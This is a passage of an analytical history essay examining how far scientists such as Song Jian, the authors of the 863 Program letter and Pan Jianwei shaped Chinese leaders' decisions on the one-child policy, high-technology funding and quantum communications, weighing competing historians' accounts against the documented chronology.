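Once Song had chosen the target, the one-child limit followed from arithmetic. In a population of constant size, the total equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy. With a life expectancy of 70, a population of 700 million needs 10 million births a year. About 29 million babies were born in 1963, and Keyfitz expected over 25 million of them to survive to the end of the century. When that group reached parenthood around 1990, 10 million births a year would have allowed each couple 2 × 10/25 = 0.8 of a child. Keyfitz's full projection also gives less than one child per couple in the 1990s.

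He wanted a calculation that an untrained reader could check. He thought the existing Chinese and foreign models of China's ageing were authoritative but too hard for such a reader to verify. Anyone can redo the sum above and see that the result depends on the 700 million. A leader shown the output of a computer model would have had more trouble finding the assumption to question.

### What the numbers left out

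The data were poor. The World Bank's *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* notes that for many years there was very little hard information on China's population, and people inferred trends from press reports and eyewitness accounts. China did not hold its next census until 1982. But bad data on the starting population would have done less harm than a bad fertility assumption. Counting 5 percent too many people in 1980 makes the 2080 figure 5 percent too high. If fertility is 5 percent lower than assumed, the youngest group is about 19 percent smaller than projected after four generations, because the error compounds with each generation.

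Parents also respond to a birth limit in ways that change numbers Song's equation treats as given. Many Chinese families wanted a son, and some that could have only one child made sure it was a boy, which lowers η. If girls make up 46 percent of births instead of 48, the critical fertility rate in the earlier example rises from 2.17 to 2.26. Other parents hid their children from officials. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten et al., 2019) lists skewed sex ratios and data made unreliable by hidden children among the problems that critics blame on the policy. The unreliable data is especially awkward for a control engineer, because the more strictly he enforces the limit, the less accurate his measurements become.

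Song's calculations of the ideal population dealt only with natural resources and left out ageing, even though his equation follows people by age and can be used to count the old. Keyfitz made that count in 1982. He found that at 10 million births a year, people over 65 would make up almost 29 percent of the population by 2045, with 53 of them for every 100 people of working age. At 15 million births a year, the ratio would peak at about 37 to 100. He saw a sharp conflict between the number of births that would suit China's natural resources and the number that would give it a manageable mix of ages.

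Deng's economic reforms also mattered. They drew huge numbers of people into the cities, which lowered fertility more than anyone had imagined, according to researchers cited by the *Wall Street Journal*. By the early 1990s, fertility had dropped below replacement. Song was still underestimating the decline in 2010, when he wrote that the population would not begin to shrink until after 2035. According to official figures, it began to shrink in 2022.

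The Pacific Research Institute (2025) reports that the United Nations' middle projection for China's population in 2100 is 633 million, within a range of 404 to 890 million. China may therefore reach roughly Song's ideal size about two decades later than he intended. It is much less likely to stay there, because his plan relied on raising fertility back to about 2.1. The government ended the one-child limit in 2015, announced a three-child limit in 2021 and has offered parents incentives. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*, a 2025 study, finds that the looser limits and incentives have not raised fertility significantly.

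## Did Song Jian's model cause the one-child policy?

Song's projections probably did not give China's leaders the idea of a one-child limit. Officials were already urging couples to stop at one child, and planning penalties for those who didn't, a year before newspapers reported his results in February 1980. He may still have helped supporters of a strict rule defeat those who wanted to allow two children. That is a much smaller role than the best-known history of the policy gives him, but a larger one than critics of that history do.

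### Birth limits in the 1970s

Mao's government was trying to slow population growth years before the one-child policy. Mao suggested a state commission for birth control in 1957, and the government created one in 1964. In 1971 the State Council set out to cut yearly population growth from 2.5 percent to 1 percent in the cities and 1.5 percent in the countryside by 1975. In *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*, the sociologist Martin Whyte (2015) rejects the argument, sometimes made in defence of the policy, that Mao had opposed birth control for so long that his successors had to act drastically.

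The campaign that followed had the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Officials wanted couples to marry in their mid-twenties, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the villages. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that much of this was compulsory. Birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unapproved pregnancies to have abortions. They also threatened to deny extra babies the household registration that families needed for ration coupons and schooling. Doctors inserted almost 14 million intrauterine devices in 1973, more than twice as many as in 1971.

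Chen and Huang report in *The power of the government* that fertility fell from 5.7 children per woman in 1969 to 2.7 in 1978. The political scientist Tyrene White estimates in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (2016) that urban fertility had fallen to about 1.5 by 1978. The leaders had therefore seen that pressure could bring births down quickly. They had also long accepted that the state could decide family size, so after Mao's death they only had to decide how many children to allow.

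### From two children to one

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1978 | Hua Guofeng, Party chairman and premier, promises population growth below 1 percent within three years |
| October 1978 | The Party leadership endorses the formula "best one, at most two" |
| January 1979 | Birth planning officials call for economic penalties on second births |
| December 1979 | Song's colleague presents their projections in Chengdu; Vice Premier Chen Muhua drops "at most two" |
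| 2 February 1980 | Chen Muhua says 95 percent of urban couples and 90 percent of rural couples must have only one child |
| 14 February 1980 | Beijing newspapers report the projections |
| 7 March 1980 | The *People's Daily* prints an article by Song and three colleagues |
| Spring 1980 | Officials and scientists hold five meetings on population |
| 25 September 1980 | The leadership issues an Open Letter calling for one child per couple |

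Most of these dates come from Liang Zhongtang's 『「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景』 (2009). Liang, a demographer, opposed the policy from the start and attended the Chengdu conference. He argues that the one-child limit grew out of Hua's promise of February 1978, the first such target in a premier's report to the legislature. Chen Muhua took charge of the State Council's birth planning group that year and needed a measure that would meet the target. Liang dates the policy from her officials' meeting in January 1979, because the government had previously relied mainly on persuasion and now planned to penalize couples for having a second child. He understates the coercion of the 1970s, but the penalties were now aimed at second births.

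Other leaders soon took the same position. In April 1979 Li Xiannian told a central work conference that the Party should encourage couples to have only one child, and in June Hua promised rewards for those who did. In August Chen Muhua wrote in the *People's Daily* that one child per couple was the main way to bring population growth to zero by 2000.

Chen Yun's part is harder to date. In a letter of 18 February 1980, Vice Premier Wang Zhen wrote that Chen Yun had "several years earlier" proposed spending two years publicising one child per couple. Liang suggests that Chen Muhua, who had long worked under Chen Yun in economic administration, got the idea from him. That is plausible, but Wang Zhen's phrase is too vague to show which of them had the idea first.

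The leaders adopted the policy mainly for economic reasons. Deng had set a goal of raising output per head to $1,000 by 2000, and a smaller population would make that easier. If total output is the same, 1.2 billion people have a quarter more each than 1.5 billion do. A politician could think of this argument without a model of age structure, though he would need someone to forecast the population's size.

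### Greenhalgh's argument

The fullest case for Song's influence is in Greenhalgh (2008), *Just One Child*, which grew out of twenty years of research on China's population politics. Her starting point is that the Party leadership needed science after Mao's death in order to survive politically. A review of *Just One Child* quotes her description of the policy as the product of "a new kind of scientific sense-making within the regime". Her explanation of why Song, rather than a demographer, benefited from this has five premises:

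1. Leaders trusted Song because he came from the strategic weapons programme, while demographers were only starting to rebuild their field.
2. Qian Xuesen supported him. The article from *Science* quoted by UC Irvine describes Song as Qian's protégé and says that Qian's backing helped him rise.
3. His team had computers, which most social scientists did not. A hundred-year projection from a machine looked more scientific than anything a demographer could work out by hand.
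4. He recruited allies. The economist Tian Xueyuan joined him as a co-author, and senior figures in science and politics helped to bring the work to the leaders' attention.
5. He redefined the problem. Demographers could discuss how to slow population growth at an acceptable cost to families. Song presented growth as an approaching catastrophe, with a target population that only a fertility rate close to one could reach.

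Leaders who accepted the fifth premise had little left to decide. Greenhalgh concludes that Song persuaded China's leaders that his solution was the only way out. Her publisher writes in its summary that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked the population policymaking process".

She follows the engineers from Chengdu to Beijing, where they looked for allies, and then into Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound. She drew on interviews, which the book lists over ten pages, and on Chinese journals of the period. But Marketplace, an American radio programme that reported on the policy's origins, found that no minutes of the key meetings are public, so the scientists' accounts of how the leaders responded are hard to check.

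Liang rejects her conclusion, but his memories of Chengdu support several of her premises. In November 1978, the organisers of the first national population conference let Song's colleague Li Guangyuan attend only as a listener, without access to the papers, because they couldn't see why an engineer would want to come. Thirteen months later, at the second conference, in Chengdu, Li told the delegates that his team could enter the data and print a century-long projection in less than an hour. Liang writes that Li "conquered" everyone present. Li Xiuzhen, who ran the State Council's birth planning office, listened from the platform with obvious pleasure.

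Liang also recalls that researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong University were working on computer projections of population. They got much less attention at Chengdu, partly because their speaker was less forceful and partly because the university lacked the missile ministry's political standing. This suggests that Song's influence came more from his connections than from his use of computers.

Some documents from Song's search for allies also survive. In early February 1980 Qian and the economist Xu Dixin each wrote to Chen Muhua, who replied at the end of the month. On 18 February Wang Zhen wrote to Hu Jiwei, the editor of the *People's Daily*, which published the article by Song's team 18 days later. All these letters appear in collections of Song's own writings. They show that people with access to the leadership promoted his work. But Wang Zhen also wrote that Chen Yun had already reached the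 same conclusion.

### Had the leaders already chosen?

Wang, Cai and Gu (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, argue that politics explains why China alone adopted so extreme a measure. In a passage quoted by Wikipedia's *One-child policy*, they write that the idea "came from leaders within the Party" and that scientists offered evidence to support it. Whyte and colleagues similarly write that the leadership was considering a one-child policy by 1978. In their account, Song's team began in 1979 to provide a scientific-sounding justification for even more ambitious targets.

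The dates strongly support this view. Song only learned that control theory could be applied to population on his trip to Europe in 1978, and Li Guangyuan then had to collect data from the statistics bureau and the police. Liang writes that the policy was already under way by the time their results appeared in the press. He infers from the letters of February 1980 that Chen Muhua had not noticed Song's research before then.

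That inference may go too far, because Chen's deputy, Li Xiuzhen, had heard the presentation in December and could have told Chen about the projections within days. On 2 February Chen told a meeting that the population would stay near 1.2 billion in 2000 only if 95 percent of urban couples and 90 percent of rural couples had one child. Liang does not identify who calculated those percentages. If Song's team did, he was influencing the details of the policy before his name appeared in the newspapers.

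White's brief account is closer to Greenhalgh's. She writes that leading scientists announced in 1979 that China had to keep its population within 1.2 billion, and then persuaded Deng that a one-child policy was absolutely necessary. But the earliest government statement Liang could find linking one child per couple to the 1.2 billion limit is Chen's speech of February 1980. The scientists could also have persuaded Deng that the policy was necessary when he already favoured it.

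Neither side's main sources are neutral. Greenhalgh relied heavily on the policy's scientific architects, and Liang spent decades campaigning against it. *中國人口政策的歷史分期* (2015), a study of the policy's phases, cautions that Liang mixes judgements about what should have happened with analysis of what did. His chronology is still hard to dismiss, because it is mostly published speeches and official documents that other historians can check. Whyte and colleagues, who think the leaders moved first, concede that the record of how the leaders made the decision is still unclear.

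Recent accounts have not settled the question. Yi Fuxian, a researcher in Wisconsin who campaigned against the policy, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2023 that the projection by Song and Tian alarmed the authorities and led to the policy. In a January 2026 article in the same paper, he says that Chen Muhua proposed the policy in 1979 with the support of Chen Yun and Deng, and that the leaders decided to carry it out only after the scientists' warning. This later version fits the 1979 speeches better, but it omits the penalties that officials were already planning in January 1979. Dan Wang's book *Breakneck* (2025), which describes China as an "engineering state", also gives Song a leading part. That account fits the book's theme very well, which is a reason to check it against the dates.

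### The decision to act and the strictness of the rule

Without Song, China would almost certainly still have had compulsory birth limits in the 1980s, and probably some campaign for one child per couple. Leaders had publicly committed to both before he had any known access to them. His work served mainly to justify those decisions.

Song had more opportunity to affect how strict and universal the rule became. In 1979 the leaders could have chosen a milder plan. That April, before Song's advice reached them, three of the country's leading demographers, Liu Zheng, Wu Cangping and Lin Fude of Renmin University, submitted a report to the central work conference. They proposed banning third births and encouraging couples to stop at one child, without opposing a second.

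The spring meetings of 1980 also considered objections. Tian writes that the Party's Central Secretariat had the General Office hold the meetings. In a 2015 interview in the Xinyang Evening News, he said that 63 people formally took part, including officials, natural scientists and social scientists, and that he drafted the report to the Secretariat. He recalled a full discussion of the problems a one-child limit might cause. Marketplace, summarising Greenhalgh, lists some of these problems: a future shortage of workers and soldiers, and too few people to care for the old. The leaders judged them less important than economic growth.

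Song's influence may have been decisive. Greenhalgh writes in *Missile Science, Population Science* that scientific decision-making broke "a political logjam", and the leaders do seem to have hesitated. Chen Muhua's group took almost three months to report on its first meeting in 1978, and the leadership took over a month more to circulate the report. Yi says the leaders announced the policy in a letter because some senior colleagues had doubts about it. The *People's Daily* printed the letter on 26 September as a call for Party and Youth League members to have only one child (Xie, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2010, *回眸与思考*). A forecast of more than four billion people from a famous missile programme would have helped anyone trying to overcome such doubts.

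But if Song persuaded the leaders that one child for everyone was the only way out, many of them soon stopped believing it. On 10 September 1981, less than a year after the Open Letter, the Central Secretariat considered relaxing the rule for farmers, either by allowing every rural couple two children or by allowing a second if the first was a girl. That December, almost all the provincial Party secretaries asked for strict control and none asked for relaxation, so the leadership gave up the more generous option.

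The 1982 directive let rural couples have a second child only if they had "real difficulties", a phrase meant to cover families whose first child was a girl. The birth planning commission kept the wording vague because it feared that a plain statement would encourage the preference for sons. Many local officials used the vagueness to refuse almost everyone. In 1983, a year with about 21 million births, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, many of them involuntary.

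In 1984 the Secretariat privately told the commission to extend the exception gradually to most of the countryside, saying that allowing second children would do little harm if third births could be stopped. The provinces took until about 1992 to change their rules to match. The officials who kept insisting on one child had careers that depended on meeting birth targets, so they would have been strict even if they had never heard of Song's model.

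The one-child rule was also stricter than its official target required. Liang notes that Song and others later used the 1982 census to project that one child per couple would give China only about 1.06 billion people in 2000. The target was a limit of 1.2 billion, which would have allowed farmers to have two children. The leaders did not have that census in 1980, so they may have believed that the target required a one-child rule. By the middle of the decade they had the census and could no longer justify the rule that way.

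### Liang's two-child alternative

Liang had proposed a national two-child policy at the 1979 Chengdu conference, arguing that a one-child limit would leave China with too many old people. He worked at the provincial Party school in Shanxi, had taught himself demography and had never attended college. According to Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*, no one at the conference spoke for or against his idea. The delegates listened much more eagerly to Li Guangyuan's forecasts, which came from a missile institute backed by a powerful ministry.

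Liang told Marketplace (2010) that in 1984 he persuaded leaders in Beijing to test his proposal in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi. Couples there could have two children if they married late and waited between births. *The Experiment of Eight Million People*, an Oxford thesis (Riley 2017), describes three other places that began similar programmes at about the same time, for different reasons. Chengde, in Hebei, was poor and needed family labour on its farms. In Enshi, in Hubei, officials wanted to limit births among ethnic minorities while giving the Han majority the same right to a second child. Jiuquan, in Gansu, allowed second births only in villages that had no unapproved births and had collected more than 80 percent of their fees.

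Yicheng county's population grew more slowly than Shanxi province's. The county had 1 percent of the province's people in 1982 and 0.87 percent in 2010, according to China Daily (2013). More than 10,000 of its rural families gave up their right to a second child. In neighbouring counties with stricter rules, some couples had three or four children.

These figures are not a clean comparison, because people may have moved away and Yicheng's fertility, like the rest of Shanxi's, had already fallen steeply before 1980. The county also kept a compulsory limit, so it cannot show what would have happened without one. But the figures do rebut the fear that allowing two children per couple would set off rapid growth. By the late 1980s, the leaders could have begun using Yicheng to test Song's claim that only a one-child limit would be enough.

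Instead, the leaders cut back the experiments. Births rose slightly in the mid-1980s, when an unusually large generation was reaching the age to have children, and the minister for birth planning, Wang Wei, lost his job over it. He and his supporters had attributed the rise to the age structure rather than the looser rules, and Riley reports that later research largely supported them. In 1988 the birth planning commission reduced the number of centrally approved two-child counties from 45 to 13. Yicheng kept its programme, but the leaders did not extend its two-child rule to the rest of the country.

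### How a temporary policy lasted 35 years

The people who designed the policy meant it to be temporary. Tian recalls that participants in the 1980 meetings planned to restrict births for one generation, about 25 years and at most 30. Song's plan held fertility at one child per couple for 20 to 40 years, and Tian was his co-author, so the model may have influenced the intended length. But a generation is also an obvious period to choose. In December 2009 Tian argued in the *People's Daily* that the planned period was over and every couple should be allowed two children, as Inter Press Service reported. The government did not allow this until six years later.

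Yi blames Song for part of the delay. He writes that after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, Song, by then a state councillor, convinced Jiang Zemin to tighten the policy. If so, Song influenced the policy's later course more directly than its adoption. But Yi gives no source for the conversation. Riley attributes the tightening to the broader conservative turn after the protests and to a census that counted 1.16 billion people, though Song could also have influenced Jiang.

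Enforcement in those years made it harder to discover that the policy was no longer needed. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed his birth target could lose a promotion however well he had done in everything else. Many officials protected themselves by not reporting births. Suppose women were having 1.5 children on average and officials hid a fifth of the births, so that the census recorded 1.2. A statistician who knew officials were hiding births would raise the figure, but he could not work out from the census whether the true number was 1.5 or 1.8.

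The officials who adjusted the census fertility rate had a reason to raise it a lot. The 2000 census found a rate of 1.22, and by Yi's account officials revised it to 1.8. According to research that Riley describes, local rules at the time would have produced a rate of 1.47 if everyone had obeyed them. A rate of 1.8 made it appear that millions of couples were breaking the rules and that the country needed more enforcement, while a rate of 1.22 would have left little to enforce. Yi reports that a spokesman for the birth planning commission acknowledged this in 2007.

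By 2005 the commission had more than 500,000 employees. Peng Peiyun, the minister who had replaced Wang Wei, headed the China Population Association from 1994 to 2007, and Yi accuses her of using the post to keep research within official limits. Riley thinks she doubted the policy and tried but failed to loosen it in the 1980s. Whichever view is right, the commission advised on whether to keep the policy and would lose most of its work if the policy ended.

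Critics inside the system had to be careful. In April 2004, sixteen demographers submitted a proposal for a gradual move to a two-child limit. The commission arranged a meeting about the proposal in June 2005 but then moved the meeting to a distant suburb, and the promised coverage in the Party press never appeared. Yi, who wanted to abolish the limits, complains that the proposal put fertility at 1.6 and warned against relaxing the rules too fast. Even the reformers may have half believed that births would surge, or they may have thought officials would not listen to anyone who denied it.

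Wang, Gu and Cai, two of whom had helped to lead the 2004 effort, argue in *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (2016) that the change came at least a decade late. They blame an entrenched bureaucracy, leaders who had made population control part of their claim to rule, and a public taught to see population growth as the cause of most of the country's problems. Greenhalgh adds that leaders came to see the policy as a terrible mistake but could not admit it. If so, the delay after the 1980s was partly due to politics rather than to leaders' mistaken beliefs.

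But fear of a surge in births did affect decisions. A study in Jiangsu province from 2007 to 2009 had found that couples were having few children mostly by choice. Yet when the government asked for advice in 2012, official demographers predicted that a national two-child policy would push fertility above 4.4 births per woman, according to Yi. In November 2013 the leadership allowed a second child only to couples in which at least one partner was an only child. Of the more than 11 million couples who qualified, only 1.69 million had applied by August 2015. Two months later, the leadership announced that every couple could have two children.

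## Did scientists also start the 863 Program and the quantum programme?

Four scientists started the 863 Program in the sense that their letter to Deng Xiaoping in March 1986 led to the review that produced it. But Deng had said for years that China's strength depended on technology, so the scientists probably gave him a plan and a reason to hurry more than a new belief. Pan Jianwei, the physicist behind China's quantum satellite, won Xi Jinping's support in a similar way. Pan's project was already under way in 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance gave Xi a reason to want it.

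### The letter

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight, partly with lasers and weapons in space. The press called it "Star Wars". In 1985 Western European governments responded with Eureka, a programme of joint civilian projects in high technology. Japan also adopted a ten-year policy for science and technology.

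Chinese space scientists were discussing SDI before anyone wrote to Deng about it. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* describes a meeting at which Ren Xinmin, one of the most influential of these scientists, argued that China must have its own crewed spacecraft and space station or fall further behind.

The letter's four authors were veterans of the weapons and space programmes. Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted it. Wang Ganchang, the nuclear physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, signed it with Chen Fangyun, a specialist in radio electronics, and Yang Jiachi, who worked on space technology and automatic control. Liu (2019), in *863计划*, writes that they revised the text for over a month before submitting it on 3 March. By his summary, it made four main claims:

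- High technology affected how strong China would be relative to other countries, so China could not stay out of the competition.
- China could not buy the most important technology from abroad.
- Starting late would mean accepting backwardness, and China would find it hard to recover.
- China should put its existing specialists to work and train new ones on real projects, in preparation for the next century.

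The second claim answered the obvious argument for buying technology abroad instead. China was importing foreign factories and equipment on a large scale, and a finance official could reasonably have asked why a poor country should pay for research when it could buy the results from others. The fourth claim served the scientists' own profession. In 1985 Deng had told the military that a major war was unlikely for years, and he was cutting a million troops, so weapons laboratories needed other work.

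Accounts differ on the letter's main message. RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) describes it as a warning that decades of militarisation had crippled civilian science. Liu's summary does not mention this. *China's Hybrid Adaptive Bureaucracy*, by Zhi and Pearson, emphasises the "shock" of SDI and of similar programmes in the Soviet Union, Japan and Europe.

The four sent their proposal privately, which spared it months of vetting by the ministries. A common Chinese account is that Deng's son-in-law Zhang Hong, who worked at the Academy of Sciences, passed it to Deng. If so, the four owed some of their success to a family connection that few other scientists had.

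### Two days and eight months

Deng responded within two days, on 5 March. In Zhi and Pearson's translation of his note, he called the suggestion very important and told Premier Zhao Ziyang to discuss it with experts and reach a decision. He added, "The decision making should be rapid. Do not delay." *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits him with personally approving the programme, but at that point he had not chosen any technologies or promised any money.

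The State Council then had more than 200 scientists review the proposal for over half a year, according to Du Xiangwan's *"两弹一星"和工程科技的创新发展* (2019). Du later became the programme's chief scientist for lasers. An expanded Politburo meeting approved the resulting outline, and the leadership circulated it on 18 November.

The outline covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials, divided into 15 themes. The themes included intelligent computers, under information technology, and intelligent robots, under automation. Japan had made intelligent computers a national goal in 1982 with its Fifth Generation project. Zhi and Pearson list lasers among the seven fields, as does the Shanghai news site Kankanews, but Liu's article in Xinmin Weekly (2019) lists "advanced defence technology" instead, which suggests that the lasers were for defence.

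Even so, the programme was more civilian than its origins suggest. Du writes that the review chose limited goals and a mix of military and civilian work, with civilian work first. Xinmin Weekly credits Deng with the civilian-first principle. Biotechnology headed the list, which surprised even biologists, and none of the four weapons scientists who wrote the letter was a biologist. The review therefore helped set the programme's priorities as well as working out the details of the scientists' proposal.

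During the review, someone asked Wang Ganchang how much money the programme would need. After a long silence he suggested 200 million yuan a year. The leadership granted 10 billion yuan for a programme meant to take about 15 years, or about 670 million a year. That was more than three times what Wang had requested, and about a third of 1 percent of that year's state spending, which Xinmin Weekly puts at about 200 billion yuan. In 1984 the leaders had given the Antarctic scientists less than they asked for. Granting more than Wang requested suggests that the leaders wanted the programme for reasons of their own.

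### What Deng already believed

In March 1978 Deng told a national science conference that science and technology were productive forces. In Marxist terms, this made them sources of a country's wealth, and it gave the Party a reason to stop treating scientists as politically suspect. Deng passed the scientists' letter to Premier Zhao, who in October 1983 had told officials to study the "new technological revolution" and how China should respond to it. RealClearWorld quotes the same phrase from the letter, so the scientists may have made their case in Zhao's own terms.

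Deng already knew that technology mattered to national strength, but the letter could still have changed his belief about how long China could wait. He had no way to judge whether lasers or biotechnology were about to become important. He admitted that October in *China Cannot Advance Without Science* (1986): "I am a layman in science, but I am enthusiastic about promoting its development." Zhi and Pearson write that the scientists persuaded him that China had to face the shock of SDI. That is plausible, but it would be much more convincing with evidence that before March he had thought China could wait.

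The letter most clearly affected his priorities and policy. Foreign governments were spending heavily and Zhao was already interested, so China would probably have had some high-technology programme by 1990 even without the letter, but it might have been smaller and run by the ministries.

### Scientists in charge

Feigenbaum (1999) goes further, crediting "bomb makers" in the subtitle of *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* with remaking Beijing's priorities, policies and institutions. The evidence is strongest for institutions. Under the existing system, ministries divided research money among themselves, then among their departments and the units below them. One official said that in integrated-circuit research, 80 percent of the budget usually stayed inside, leaving 20 percent for research institutions in the rest of the country.

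The scientists who founded the 863 Program argued that this system was too slow, and they got a different one. Money went from the Ministry of Finance to a State Council steering committee, then to each field's chief scientist, and then to the project leaders. Committees of scientists decided what to develop and how to spend the money. Other weapons scientists oversaw the committees. Zhu Guangya was in overall charge, and Song Jian headed the commission that supervised the programme.

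This arrangement began to weaken within five years. In 1991 Deng wrote an inscription for the programme: "Develop high technology, realise industrialisation." Officials took this as an instruction, and in 1992 they created special projects to build prototypes of industrial products and reduced the scientists on those projects to consultants. From 1994 to 2000 the special projects received more than half of the budget. The science ministry took over most decisions in 2001 and made the remaining groups of scientists outside advisers in 2006. A retired official told Zhi and Pearson that the new attitude was "we invest, so we should decide."

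By then, how quickly a project was approved depended on the minister. Wan Gang, an expert on electric vehicles who became minister in 2007, wanted some ready for the Beijing Olympics. That project won approval in less than a month, while others took more than 200 days. The government ended the 863 Program in 2016.

### Quantum keys before Snowden

Quantum communication is mainly a way for two parties to share a secret key, which they then use to encrypt ordinary messages. The sender transmits single photons, or particles of light, and prepares each in one of two ways, chosen at random. The receiver measures each photon in one of two ways, also chosen at random. They then compare their choices, but not their results, and keep only the bits for which the choices matched.

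An eavesdropper has to guess how to measure each photon, and half her guesses are wrong. A wrong guess disturbs the photon, so the receiver gets the wrong bit half the time. She therefore causes errors in a quarter of the bits that the two parties keep. If they check 20 of these bits, the chance of finding no error is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. If they find too many errors, they discard the key and start again.

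This protects the key only while it is travelling. Optical fibre absorbs photons, so a long line needs relay stations, and anyone who controls a station can read the keys passing through it. In a 2019 Washington Post article, *Chinese scientists are at the forefront of the quantum revolution*, the American physicist Jonathan Dowling predicted that China would "go black" to foreign eavesdroppers within two to three years. Others quoted in the article thought attackers could still get in by manipulating the people who ran the network.

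Pan, who took his doctorate in Vienna under the physicist Anton Zeilinger, became the technology's leading advocate in China. His main projects, and the leaders' attention to them, developed as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Pan and the space engineer Wang Jianyu start work on a quantum satellite |
| June 2013 | Newspapers publish the first Snowden documents |
| July 2013 | Xi meets Pan |
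| September 2013 | Xi and other Politburo members visit a quantum communications company |
| 16 August 2016 | China launches the satellite, Micius |
| 29 September 2017 | A quantum line between Beijing and Shanghai opens |
| 16 October 2020 | The Politburo holds a study session on quantum technology |

The starting date comes from Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post, who reported at the launch that the two men had teamed up eight years earlier. That was five years before the Snowden disclosures and four before Xi became general secretary. There was also already a security case for the technology. In 2008 the physicist Chen Zengbing argued that quantum keys suited confidential information better than traditional methods did, according to *China's Quantum Ambitions*, a paper in a Yale journal of international affairs. Neither Snowden nor Xi can therefore explain why the satellite project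 began.

### What Snowden changed

Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed documents describing American surveillance around the world, including in China. Within three months Xi had twice discussed quantum communications with Chinese researchers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Quantum Leap (Part 1)* identifies the company that he and other Politburo members visited that September as Anhui Quantum Communication Technology. The company had grown out of Pan's university, and its staff had a commercial interest in what the leaders concluded.

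In *How Edward Snowden's Leaks Benefited China*, McKivergan quotes a June 2014 South China Morning Post report that China had started building the world's longest quantum network. The newspaper attributed the leaders' interest in new internet infrastructure to Snowden's revelation that the United States was targeting the main lines of existing networks. Pan has also credited Snowden with motivating China's quantum research. Scientists usually have reason to exaggerate their own part in a decision, so Pan's account is more believable because he shares the credit, although that account also presents his research as a national necessity.

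To pay for a quantum network, the leaders had to believe that American agencies could read Chinese communications and that quantum keys would stop them. They could learn the first from the newspapers and presumably from their own security services. Few people apart from Pan and his colleagues could have told them the second with any authority, so if a scientist did transmit a belief to Xi in this case, it was probably the second.

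The quantum programme was also the more doubtful of the two. McKivergan reports that some experts, including at the NSA, were sceptical that quantum communication could work on a large scale. China could instead have used encryption based on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer, which needs no satellites and can run on ordinary equipment. It is unclear whether anyone proposed this to Xi in 2013.

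Micius succeeded as an experiment. China Daily's *Scientists Lead China's Quantum Ambitions* (2016) describes it as a 640-kilogram satellite for testing quantum key distribution and other physics, with Pan as chief scientist. Inside Science's *Is China the Leader in Quantum Communications?* recounts that on the day the Beijing–Shanghai line opened, Zeilinger received a video call in Vienna encrypted with the satellite's help.

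### The study session of October 2020

Xue Qikun, a vice-president of Tsinghua University, gave the lecture on 16 October 2020. He was known for his work on an effect in magnetic materials rather than for quantum communications. The official readout, published by the State Council of China, records that he offered opinions and suggestions but doesn't include them.

Xi's remarks take up most of the readout. He said that quantum technology mattered for economic development and national security, and that China had real strength in the field but many weak links. He called for independent innovation, secure supply chains and better top-level design. He wanted to give leading scientists more control over staff, money and technical choices, much as the 863 Program did at first. He mentioned quantum communications only as an example of an emerging industry that China should foster.

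By then the leaders seem to have been more worried about being cut off from foreign technology than about eavesdropping. The United States had recently cut off the Chinese company Huawei's access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *China advances quantum sci-tech, early blueprint to 'counter tech blockade'* (2020) presented the session as a response to such pressure.

The session can't have started the quantum programme, because the satellite and the Beijing–Shanghai line were already working. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists expect better development of quantum science and technology* (2020) cites an article in which Pan said that China was already setting up a national quantum laboratory. The scientists didn't control the session's timing either. According to the East Asian Institute's *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), the Party's Central Policy Research Office picks the topics,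 and preparing a session can take months.

After Xi's speech, the scientists repeated what he had said. Pan called quantum technology "a strategic field related to national security and high-quality development" and asked for top-level design. Guo Guoping, who led the founding of China's first quantum computing company, called the speech "an important weathervane". Pan may have suggested some of these phrases to Xi's drafters beforehand, but the public record shows only that scientists quoted Xi afterwards.

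### The two cases compared

Deng replied to the scientists' 1986 letter in two days, and a national programme followed within nine months. Pan had been working on his satellite for five years before he met Xi, and needed three more to launch it. The scientists who wrote to Deng needed a leader's decision before their programme could exist, whereas Pan already had a project and needed a leader mainly to expand it. The difference in timing therefore doesn't mean that Xi was slower to listen than Deng.

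The two cases also differ in how the scientists gained access. Deng knew that the scientists who wrote the letter had built bombs and satellites. Pan had no such record in weapons, so his case shows that a civilian scientist could still get top leaders to listen in 2013. He could also show them working equipment, which is easier for a politician to assess than a forecast.

Rival advice had a clearer role in the 863 Program than in the quantum programme. The 200 reviewers in 1986 could add or drop fields, and they probably helped make the programme more civilian. But many of them could expect funding from it, so they were better suited to choosing between technologies than to judging whether China should fund any of them. In 2013 Xi heard from Pan and from a company selling quantum technology, and both wanted the programme to go ahead.

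Foreign programmes mattered in both cases, but Deng depended more than Xi on scientists to interpret them. In 1986 Deng needed specialists to tell him what a distant American research project might mean for China, while in 2013 Xi did not need a physicist to explain why American spying was a threat. The specialists may have overestimated the American project, since the United States gave up the original plan in 1993 without building the missile shield.

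The quantum case therefore shows that a scientist under Xi can win support for a remedy to a danger Xi already sees. It is much weaker evidence that a scientist could convince him of a danger he had not recognised, or persuade him to give up a policy he liked. Pan has kept promoting his programme and aims to offer a worldwide service by 2027 (Ling, *China's 'father of quantum' says global secure communications just 3 years away*). At a later study session, on future industries, Xi told officials at every level to study frontier science so that they could make sound decisions (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*). But Xi's known meeting with Pan took place in his first year as general secretary, when he had much less control over the Party than he has now, and Pan was bringing him good news.

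## When did leaders overrule scientists?

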